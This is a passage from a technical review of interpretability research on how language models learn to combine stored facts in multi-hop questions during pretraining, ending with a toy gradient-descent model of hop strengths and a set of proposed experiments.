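| Circuits in finished models | No | Yes | Yes |

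A small test by Lin and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap. They gave checkpoints of a pretrained model one worked example and asked each checkpoint to repeat the name of a bridge entity. They conclude that models learn the identity bridge during pretraining. This is weak evidence about two-hop questions, because a model can repeat a word from the prompt by simple copying. The test doesn't show whether the internal state that produces the bridge entity's name as an answer can also start another lookup.

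### Thirteen questions in OLMo

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested when a pretrained model begins to answer two-hop questions. An example of a two-hop question is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. They would reject this question because Johansson was also born in the United States, so a model could link her name directly to the answer.

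One study tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, saved every 1,000 steps. It searched all of the model's training text to make sure that each question's subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. It also dropped any question that the model might have been guessing at any checkpoint, for example because the model gave the same answer when the prompt left out the person's name.

This left 110 questions for which OLMo learned each of the two facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts.

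If the two facts and the two-hop answer had appeared in random order, the two-hop answer would have come last in only about four of the 13 cases. The order therefore fits a chain of lookups. But single facts are also easier and appeared directly in OLMo's training text, so they would probably have come first even if the model answered the two-hop question in some other way.

OLMo never answered the other 97 questions correctly, although it recalled both facts at some point (not necessarily at the same checkpoint). As in the small models, recalling two facts was usually not enough to combine them. Yang and colleagues consider 13 successes too few for quantitative analysis, but present them as evidence that a model can learn to combine facts from pretraining alone. They tested only answers, so the first lookup could have worked long before the two-hop answer appeared.

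### Larger models, and facts in the prompt

Yang and colleagues also tested 41 finished models, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts and told it to answer without writing the intermediate step. The results for two of the strongest depended heavily on the type of bridge entity:

| Model | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
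| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity. The country scores are based on at most 166 questions. These scores seem fairly robust to shortcuts, since removing questions whose subject and answer appeared together in Google Search results lowered them by only about 3% (relative). When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly.

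Both models date from 2024, so these scores shouldn't be taken as the limit for current frontier models. They show that a single average can hide a skill that works well for some facts and hardly at all for others. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference inside Mistral 7B, an open model, where they could read the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the facts in the prompt so that the model did not need to store them. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that three new people were each born in the same year as one of them, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. The largest models had 8 billion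 parameters and cost about $100,000 each to train.

After training on 1 trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter transformers answered about 50% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest would get the same score. All the smaller models scored within five percentage points of guessing, as did the 8-billion-parameter models that replaced attention with other designs. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements.

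The models had trouble following the extra link, but they could easily find a fact in the prompt. When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model answered at least 99% of questions correctly.

This result is surprisingly poor compared with that of the tiny transformer of Guo and colleagues, which learned to follow two links in about 800 steps. That model trained only on chains, whereas following a chain without writing out the steps may seldom help a model predict ordinary text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding chain-following examples early in pretraining, but all 64 runs used the same kind of text, so they don't test this. Allen-Zhu also expects that larger models may well learn the skill, which fits Muşat's finding that some large models can follow chains of up to five equations in the prompt.

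The GPT-4o and 8-billion-parameter results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ in size and training and the questions use facts from different sources. Allen-Zhu tested two-hop questions only on final checkpoints, so the result can't show when the partial ability appeared.

### Facts that a model has used in a chain

Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because pretraining text often combines facts about them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such exposure by training GPT-2 models from scratch on synthetic biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy.

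The researchers added training text about one group of people that combined two facts, such as a sentence giving the birthday of a person's friend. The other group appeared only in ordinary biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested the models on questions about everyone else.

With the best of nine kinds of added text, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining people in the first group. For the second group, accuracy was 1% or 2% with all nine kinds. A model with a design like Llama's showed the clearest contrast, correctly answering 99% of single-fact questions about the second group but only 1% of two-hop questions.

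The wording of the added text also affected two-hop accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 2%, even for people in the first group, when the text named the friend before giving the birthday, but rose to between 54% and 71% when the text omitted the name. When the text names the friend, the model can predict the birthday as an ordinary single fact, so it is not trained to find the friend internally.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts is necessary, and that it teaches the model associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. However, their experiment can't show which hop fails, because the friends and enemies of people in the second group also belonged to that group, so every two-hop question about them combined two OOD facts. Ye and colleagues found that a model can eventually combine an OOD first fact with an ID second fact, but Karmim and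 colleagues' experiment didn't include such questions. Their experiment also leaves open whether related facts that appear near each other in ordinary text can replace explicit combinations.

Whether a model "knows" a fact depends on how researchers ask for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If all the formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that could recall it in one format should also recall it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, the model did not recall the fact in the second format when expected. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

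Elhelo and colleagues left multi-hop questions out of the checkpoint study because the bridge entities complicated the comparison, but they included them in a study of finished models. They searched for the attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needed for one fact in one format, counting the first hop and the second hop as separate formats. The sets barely overlapped. For facts about official languages in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on its own fact and format, but by no more than 8% on other facts or on the same fact in other formats.

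This resembles the separate copies that Wang, Yue and colleagues found in small transformers. It is weaker evidence because the search looked for parts whose removal would affect one format and not the others. Such parts can exist even if the formats share the rest of the machinery for recalling the fact.

### Do combined skills come after their parts?

Thirteen OLMo questions are too few to establish a general order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for one by testing 53 simple skills and 38 combinations of skills on OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One combination turns "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". For each model, they tested about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion training tokens and recorded when accuracy on each skill first passed a fixed threshold.

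In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. The order of all the tasks was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). The agreement was much weaker with a threshold set relative to each model's best score on the task.

Some of this order follows from the scoring, because a chain fails if any step does. If two steps each succeed 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds about 72% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, both steps would pass but the chain would not.

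Liu and colleagues used a model's accuracy on tasks with similar internal representations to predict how its accuracy on a combination of skills would change during training. The predictions worked fairly well, with an average $R^2$ between about 0.68 and 0.84. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combinations therefore seem to share some feature that their separate parts lack, although a correlation of this kind isn't enough to identify a circuit.

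Most steps in these tasks transform a word in the prompt. Some, such as translation, also need stored knowledge, but the typical combination of steps is quite different from finding Robert and then his teacher.

### Skills that disappear between checkpoints

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that OLMo 3 and Apertus models often lose a skill after first showing it, so dating a skill by its first success makes less sense for these models. In one test, the model sees arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then has to solve one whose answer is not 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

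Another test gives the model 90 to 102 biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure and has it answer as that person. A one-hop question asks for the person's name. A two-hop question might ask for the name of their doctor, so the model has to infer the person's identity from the prompt and then recall a stored fact.

From 2 trillion tokens onward, the OLMo 3 model identified Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the two-hop questions still swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Finding the bridge entity was therefore not the main difficulty, at least when the question asked for it directly. The second fact may have become harder to recall at some checkpoints, or the model may have failed to use an identity it could name when asked directly. Asking the model at the same checkpoints who Hitler's doctor was would help distinguish these explanations.

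Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler causes of the swings in their tests. Accuracy on common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period. One more training step on randomly chosen text hardly changed the model's answers, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. In most of the tests, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers also swung, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the swings. That last check doesn't cover the questions about historical figures, for which they graded the model's written answers, so some of the two-hop swing could come from changes in how the model phrases its answers.

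General circuits and simpler pattern-matching circuits may compete for limited capacity, with recent training data determining which dominates. The study that proposed this didn't trace any circuits, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

The swings affect any estimate of when a hop forms. Each of OLMo's 13 successes had to occur at only one of 557 checkpoints, so they could include answers that the model soon lost. A causal map of a pretrained model would need closely spaced checkpoints before and after onset, and would need to show the model's accuracy at each one.

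### Lasting functions, changing parts

Circuit studies of pretraining checkpoints suggest that a circuit's parts can change even when its function doesn't. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found circuits at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- After a sentence in which John gives something to the other person present, the model has to name that person.
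- The model has to choose a pronoun that fits a name.
- Given the year a war began, the model has to complete a later year for its end.
- The model has to match a verb to its subject.

Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute, so Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. They then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The final check is causal because it replaces the activations of components outside this set with activations from a corrupted input.

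Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens in most models. The heads that copy the correct name in the first task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at about the same time as the model learned the task. The timing was similar across model sizes, but this comparison is rough because there are only about four checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Pythia was trained on 2.1 million tokens per step, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in this period.

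Later in training, some heads performed their original function more weakly or not at all, but the model stayed accurate. Tigges and colleagues examined the name task in detail and found that other heads took over these functions and the overall algorithm stayed the same. The size of the circuit also fluctuated.

A multi-hop circuit could change in the same way. If the head that retrieves Robert stopped working and another head in a higher layer replaced it, the effect on the map would move to that layer without any change in how the model answers. If the new head were in the same layer, patching the whole residual stream might show no change.

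Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied a task closer to a single hop. They tested 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*, on another training run of OLMo 7B, using 40 checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 200,000 and the finished model. The model first reached 80% accuracy at step 25,000 for facts about places and other categories such as sports and languages, but only at step 70,000 for facts whose answers were people's names. The hops in a two-hop question that joins these two kinds of fact could therefore become available at different times simply because one fact is harder to learn.

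Hakimi and colleagues found the components involved by working backwards from each predicted token and keeping the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They then sorted the components by whether they contributed across the whole sentence, to the entities, to answers for one relation, or only to the answer for one fact. The threshold for counting a component was low, at just over a tenth of the relevant tokens on average. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

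Heads that contributed broadly were the most consistent over time, and the middle layers changed less than the early and late ones. Hakimi and colleagues also report that feed-forward layers were more stable than attention heads. Heads specific to individual answers changed the most. Of all such heads found at step 200,000 or in the finished model, only about 20% appeared in both. The finished model had trained for more than three times as many steps, so this low overlap doesn't mean that these heads change rapidly from one checkpoint to the next.

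The method measures how much a component contributes to the prediction, but it does not intervene to test whether the model needs that component. Hakimi and colleagues tested only single facts, and none of the four tasks used by Tigges and colleagues requires a chain of stored facts. Their findings therefore give reason to expect that the components of multi-hop circuits change during training, but they are not direct evidence of it.

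### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

In finished pretrained models, even the order of the hops across layers can be hard to determine. *Layer-Order Inversion* examined two- to four-hop questions in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using only those for which the model answered both the whole chain and each individual fact correctly.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes. They took a state from the model as it read the question and inserted it at a placeholder in an unrelated prompt. That prompt briefly describes several named things, so the model continues by naming and describing whatever the inserted state represents. They recorded the lowest layer whose state made the model name each entity.

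In Llama 3, the answer often became readable at the last token before the first bridge entity did at the subject, the reverse of what successive lookups would produce:

| Hops | Average first layer for the first bridge entity, at the subject | Average first layer for the answer, at the last token | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
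| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

The last column covers only the questions for which both entities were readable (258, 185 and 116). Two-hop questions show no inversion on average, as the study reports, but more than a third of them do individually. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average even for four-hop questions, at layer 5.37 compared with 9.47.

An answer readable at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that first forms at layer 5 or 6. The model might link the subject or relation words directly to likely answers. It might also represent the bridge entity earlier in a form that Patchscopes can't decode, since small models can use bridge entities that the logit lens misses.

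Some of the early answers are probably correct by chance. States from low layers often make the model produce unrelated text, which can include a common country or city that happens to be the answer. The researchers therefore removed the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The average gap for four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they filtered across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they filtered separately for each question. The inversion remained in both cases, but in the first it was very small on average.

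The researchers propose that low layers retrieve many related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in higher layers then selects the answer. To test whether the early signals affect the answer, they replaced individual states with those from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing states at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing states at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing them at the subject.

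So in Llama 3, where the average order reversed, the early answer signal had relatively little influence. The model may still have reached its final answer through the bridge entities while a rough guess was already readable elsewhere. The reversed order shows that the layer where an entity becomes readable is a poor guide to its place in the chain, but it doesn't show that the model skipped the chain.

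It also doesn't contradict the hop-ordered layers in small models, because that evidence came mainly from patching, on questions that offered few shortcuts. The equivalent test in a pretrained model would replace one bridge entity with another and check whether the answer changes to match. Questions whose bridge entity is a country would be a good place to start, since the strongest 2024 models answered most of them. A model with public checkpoints would also have to answer enough of them. OLMo 7B is probably too weak, with only 13 successes across all types of question.

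## Why hops can appear together or one after another

When training rewards only the final answer, a model gets no separate signal for each hop, so improving one hop lowers the loss only to the extent that the other hops already work. Suppose the model gets slightly better at finding Jennifer's instructor but still can't look up that person's teacher. Its answers are no better than before, so the loss barely falls.

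Animal trainers deal with the same problem by shaping, or teaching the parts of a task before the whole. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) gives the example of a mouse that must learn several smaller things, such as how to use the reward port, before it can earn water in a decision task. In the paper's theory of reinforcement learning, the choice of curriculum affects both training time and robustness to noise.

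### An illustrative model with one number per hop

A very simple model shows how the credit problem affects timing. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a transformer. Each of k hops has a strength $a_i$, and the strengths multiply to give $p$, which stands for how well the whole chain works. The loss is zero when $p = 1$:

$$p = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

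Gradient descent in continuous time changes each strength at the rate $-\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a_i$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $a_i$ is the product of the other strengths, so

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = (1-p)\prod_{j \neq i} a_j$$

When four hops each have a strength of 0.1, each strength grows at a rate of only about 0.001. If three of them had a strength of 1 instead, the one still at 0.1 would grow at a rate of 0.9.

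When all the strengths start equal, they stay equal, and the time for each to grow from $a_0$ to 0.9 is

$$T = \int_{a_0}^{0.9} \frac{da}{a^{k-1}(1-a^k)}$$

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. In the first row below, all the other hops are fixed at 1.

| Weak hops | Each starts at 0.1 | Each starts at 0.05 | Their product starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
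| 2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 4.9 |

When four hops start at 0.1, their strengths take 37.5 time units to reach 0.2. The value of $p$ stays below 0.1 until time 48.6, then climbs to 0.66 in about 1.4 units, which would look like a sudden jump.

The steep increase from 3 to 50 depends on the starting values. In the last column, where the whole chain starts equally strong at every length, four hops take only about 1.6 times as long as two. These times therefore shouldn't be matched to the ×1, ×10 and ×100 budgets that Yao and colleagues found, which also measure the number of training questions rather than training time.

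### Why the strengths rise together

Multiplying the growth rate of $a_i$ by $2a_i$ gives the growth rate of its square:

$$\frac{d(a_i^2)}{dt} = 2p(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every hop, so the squares of all the strengths grow at the same rate and the differences between the squares never change. If every hop starts weak, those differences are small, so no hop can become strong while another stays weak. The parts of Guo and colleagues' three-parameter attention model also jumped together because each depended on the others.

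When the hops start weak but at different strengths, they form slightly one after another. With starting strengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the strongest hop reaches 0.5 at about time 5.5 and the weakest at about 7.1. Over that period $p$ rises only from 0.02 to 0.10, so all four hops pass 0.5, strongest first, before the chain has much effect on the answer. Their final strengths are nearly equal, between 0.97 and 1.04.

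If the first of two hops starts at a strength of 1 and the second at 0.1, nearly all the remaining progress comes from the second. This resembles the two-hop model of Wang, Yue and colleagues, in which training on single facts made the bridge entity readable early. The second hop forms later than the first, but the process as a whole is faster. The product of the two strengths reaches 0.9 after about 1.4 time units, compared with 3.4 when both hops start at 0.1. A strong first hop therefore can't explain why grokking took hundreds of thousands of steps.

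A curriculum makes hops form in sequence. Training on two-hop questions brings the strengths of the first two hops to 0.9 in 3.0 time units. If finished hops then stay at 1, the third and fourth hops take 2.2 units each, for a total of 7.4 units, compared with 50 without the curriculum.

Mixing the question lengths from the start also produces a sequence. If the training loss is the sum of the losses for two-, three- and four-hop questions, the first two strengths rise first, then the third, then the fourth. The whole chain takes about 4 time units to form, or about 12 if the three kinds of question have to share the same number of training steps.

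Contrary to the illustration, mixing did not reduce the number of four-hop questions the model needed in Yao and colleagues' larger population. But for three-hop questions at the ×5 budget, adding two-hop questions raised average accuracy from 4.9% to 38.7%, although the three runs varied widely. Shorter questions may help only when a model can learn them well enough, and soon enough, to build on them. The illustrative model is based on the assumption that this happens.

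### What the model omits

In the four-hop experiment, each hop involves 2,000 stored facts, and one number can't represent how well a model has learned each of them. A training question helps the model learn only the facts needed to answer it, so different facts could become usable at different times. The illustrative model also has no held-out questions, so it can't explain why training on one million questions failed and training on two million worked.

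It also leaves out memorized answers, which leave less error for the chain to correct. If memorized answers already supply 99% of the correct output, very weak hops grow about 100 times more slowly, and $p$ stops at 0.01 unless something, such as a pressure towards more efficient circuits, weakens them.

Weight decay could stop a long chain from forming at all. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum a_i^2$, the growth rate becomes

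$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = (1-p)\prod_{j \neq i} a_j - \lambda a_i$$

When each hop starts at a strength of 0.1, the strengths grow only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.99 for two hops, 0.1 for three and 0.01 for four. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a three-hop chain would form, but the strengths in a four-hop chain would shrink towards zero.

Yao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, but that number isn't comparable to $\lambda$ because their optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A tiny but consistent gradient can therefore still produce a normal-sized step. In the extreme case, every strength would grow at the same constant speed and the long plateau would disappear. Real gradients are noisy, and the noise could hide a very weak signal, so some of the plateau would probably remain. These details affect the times in the table, but not whether strengths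 that start equal grow together.

### Stages in deep linear networks

The illustrative model is a special case of an older theory. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no other operations in between. They split what the network has to learn into modes. Each mode is an independent pattern that connects one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength $s$ set by the training data. If $a_i$ is the contribution of the matrix in layer $i$ to one mode, training minimizes

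$$E = \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big(s - \prod_i a_i\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, this is the loss used above, and Saxe and colleagues also derive the constant gaps between squares.

Their networks alternate between plateaus and rapid improvement because they learn different modes at different times. In a network with two matrices, the time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the mode's strength. Within one mode, the contributions of all the layers rise together if they start out equally weak, so the plateaus are not evidence that hops form in stages. For multi-hop questions, the closest equivalent would be a model that learns common kinds of question before rare ones, with all the hops for each kind forming together. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the facts most often used as second hops become usable first.

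These results require strong assumptions:

- The input features are uncorrelated and equally variable.
- The modes start out separate, so that learning one doesn't disturb another.
- Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

Saxe and colleagues found that the equations also gave a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task. They warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. A fact lookup is a harder case because the model has to combine an entity with a relation, a step that has no equivalent in the theory.

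They also found that depth doesn't have to slow learning much if the product of the layers starts near its final size. Pretraining the layers one at a time can achieve this if the structure of the inputs matches the task. A curriculum may help in a similar way, because it strengthens part of the chain before training on the full task begins.

### Multi-step proofs that avoid the credit problem

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can learn to find paths in a tree. The prompt lists the tree's edges, its root and a goal at the end of one branch. The model first writes the path from the goal to the root, then writes it in reverse. One head finds the next node, and the other controls when the model changes direction.

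These two stages are parts of the written answer, and the model does not learn them one after the other. Training provides the correct earlier steps as input and the correct output for every step, so each hop is in effect a one-hop task. The two heads also have separate terms in the loss, so training can improve either one before the other works.

Hops can also form together because they share parameters. In the simpler version of the task, which asks only for the path from goal to root, a single head performs every step with the same trainable matrix, so an update that improves one step improves them all. Looped transformers reuse parameters in a similar way, so if their hops form together, this sharing could be the reason, even without a credit problem.

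The proof divides training into phases according to how far the attention weights have grown. While writing the path back to the root, the model has to look up edges in the prompt instead of rereading its own earlier steps. The weight that controls this choice first moves in the wrong direction before reversing, whereas every strength in the illustrative model only grows. The proof assumes perfect binary trees in training, node vectors at right angles to one another, and attention weights that start at zero.

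### When partial progress leaves no trace

Wang, Nichani and colleagues address the credit problem more directly by studying chains that alternate between given and hidden rearrangements. Their lower bound applies to learners that see only approximate averages over the training data. With $N$ elements and $k$ steps, such a learner needs either a number of queries or a level of precision that grows like $N^{ck}$ for some constant $c > 0$, even though roughly $Nk$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden rearrangements.

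A partly correct chain is almost useless for predicting the final answer. If a model has learned only some of the hidden rearrangements, its output is nearly uncorrelated with the correct answer, and averages over the data hardly reveal its progress. The weak credit in the illustrative model is a mild version of this problem. The problem may be less severe for the four-hop questions because single facts also appear in the training data.

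Shorter chains solve the problem by giving the earlier layers their own targets. In the proof for mixed training, all attention starts out uniform. A layer that attends equally to everything passes on no useful signal, so the gradients for all the layers above it are zero. The first gradient step therefore trains only layer 1, the second trains layer 2, and so on, even though the data includes every chain length from the start.

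Layer 1 learns all $k$ hidden rearrangements in the same step, and the later layers then learn to combine them, so the order does not run from the first hop to the last. Measuring each hop separately might therefore show all the single lookups appearing together, followed by the ability to combine them.

The proof depends on a specially constructed network in which each layer has one attention head and writes its result to a reserved part of the residual stream. Each chain length has its own output matrix, and each layer learns its attention pattern in one large gradient step.

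Wang, Nichani and colleagues also tested a standard transformer, with MLPs and the Adam optimizer. It learned four-step chains when trained on a mix of 100,000 one-, two- and four-step examples, but failed when trained only on four-step chains. Mixing chain lengths can therefore help even when some of the proof's assumptions don't hold. However, this task was much smaller than the four-hop questions Yao and colleagues used.

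### Predictions that separate late learning from late measurement

In the four-hop model of Yao and colleagues, the measurement ceiling may have hidden hops that formed before step 17,000. In the illustrative model, the ceiling hides the order completely. Removing any hop sets its strength to zero, and $p$ with it, so the measured effect is $p$ for every hop, no matter which is strongest. Dividing the effect by $p$ doesn't reveal the order either, because the result is 1 for every hop.

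The model also makes it less likely that training on final answers alone explains an early first hop. With only that signal, all the squares grow at the same rate, so the first hop couldn't become strong thousands of steps before the others. It would need a signal of its own, which the single facts in the training data might provide. Even then, a chain missing only its last hop should improve quickly, so a long delay would require another obstacle, such as the upper layers not yet having stored some facts.

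Three tests could help to settle the question:

- **Measure the bridge entities inside the model.** If the ceiling is hiding an earlier first hop, probes at each checkpoint should find Robert well before step 17,000. If the hops form together, the probes should begin to find all three bridge entities at about the same time.
- **Train one hop separately.** Starting from a checkpoint at step 10,000, researchers could continue training two copies and give one of them an extra target that rewards it for representing Robert at the last token. If all the hops are still weak, this copy should reach the jump much sooner. In the illustrative model, fixing one of four hops at 1 cuts the time from 50 to 9.5. If the first hop already works, the extra target should make little difference.
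- **Look at how the answer's probability grows.** When three or more hops are equally weak, the logarithm of $p$ rises faster and faster until the chain nearly works. With two weak hops it rises in a straight line at first, and with one it rises quickly and then slows. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes a similar contrast, in which deep networks learn each mode along an S-shaped curve and shallow ones improve fastest at the start.

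The extra-target test is probably the most informative, because it changes one hop and measures the effect on the others. Any extra target might speed up training, so the test needs a control. Researchers could train another copy of the model with the same kind of target for an unrelated person. The test based on the answer's probability is the weakest, because random guessing already gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.01, which would hide most of the early growth in $p$.
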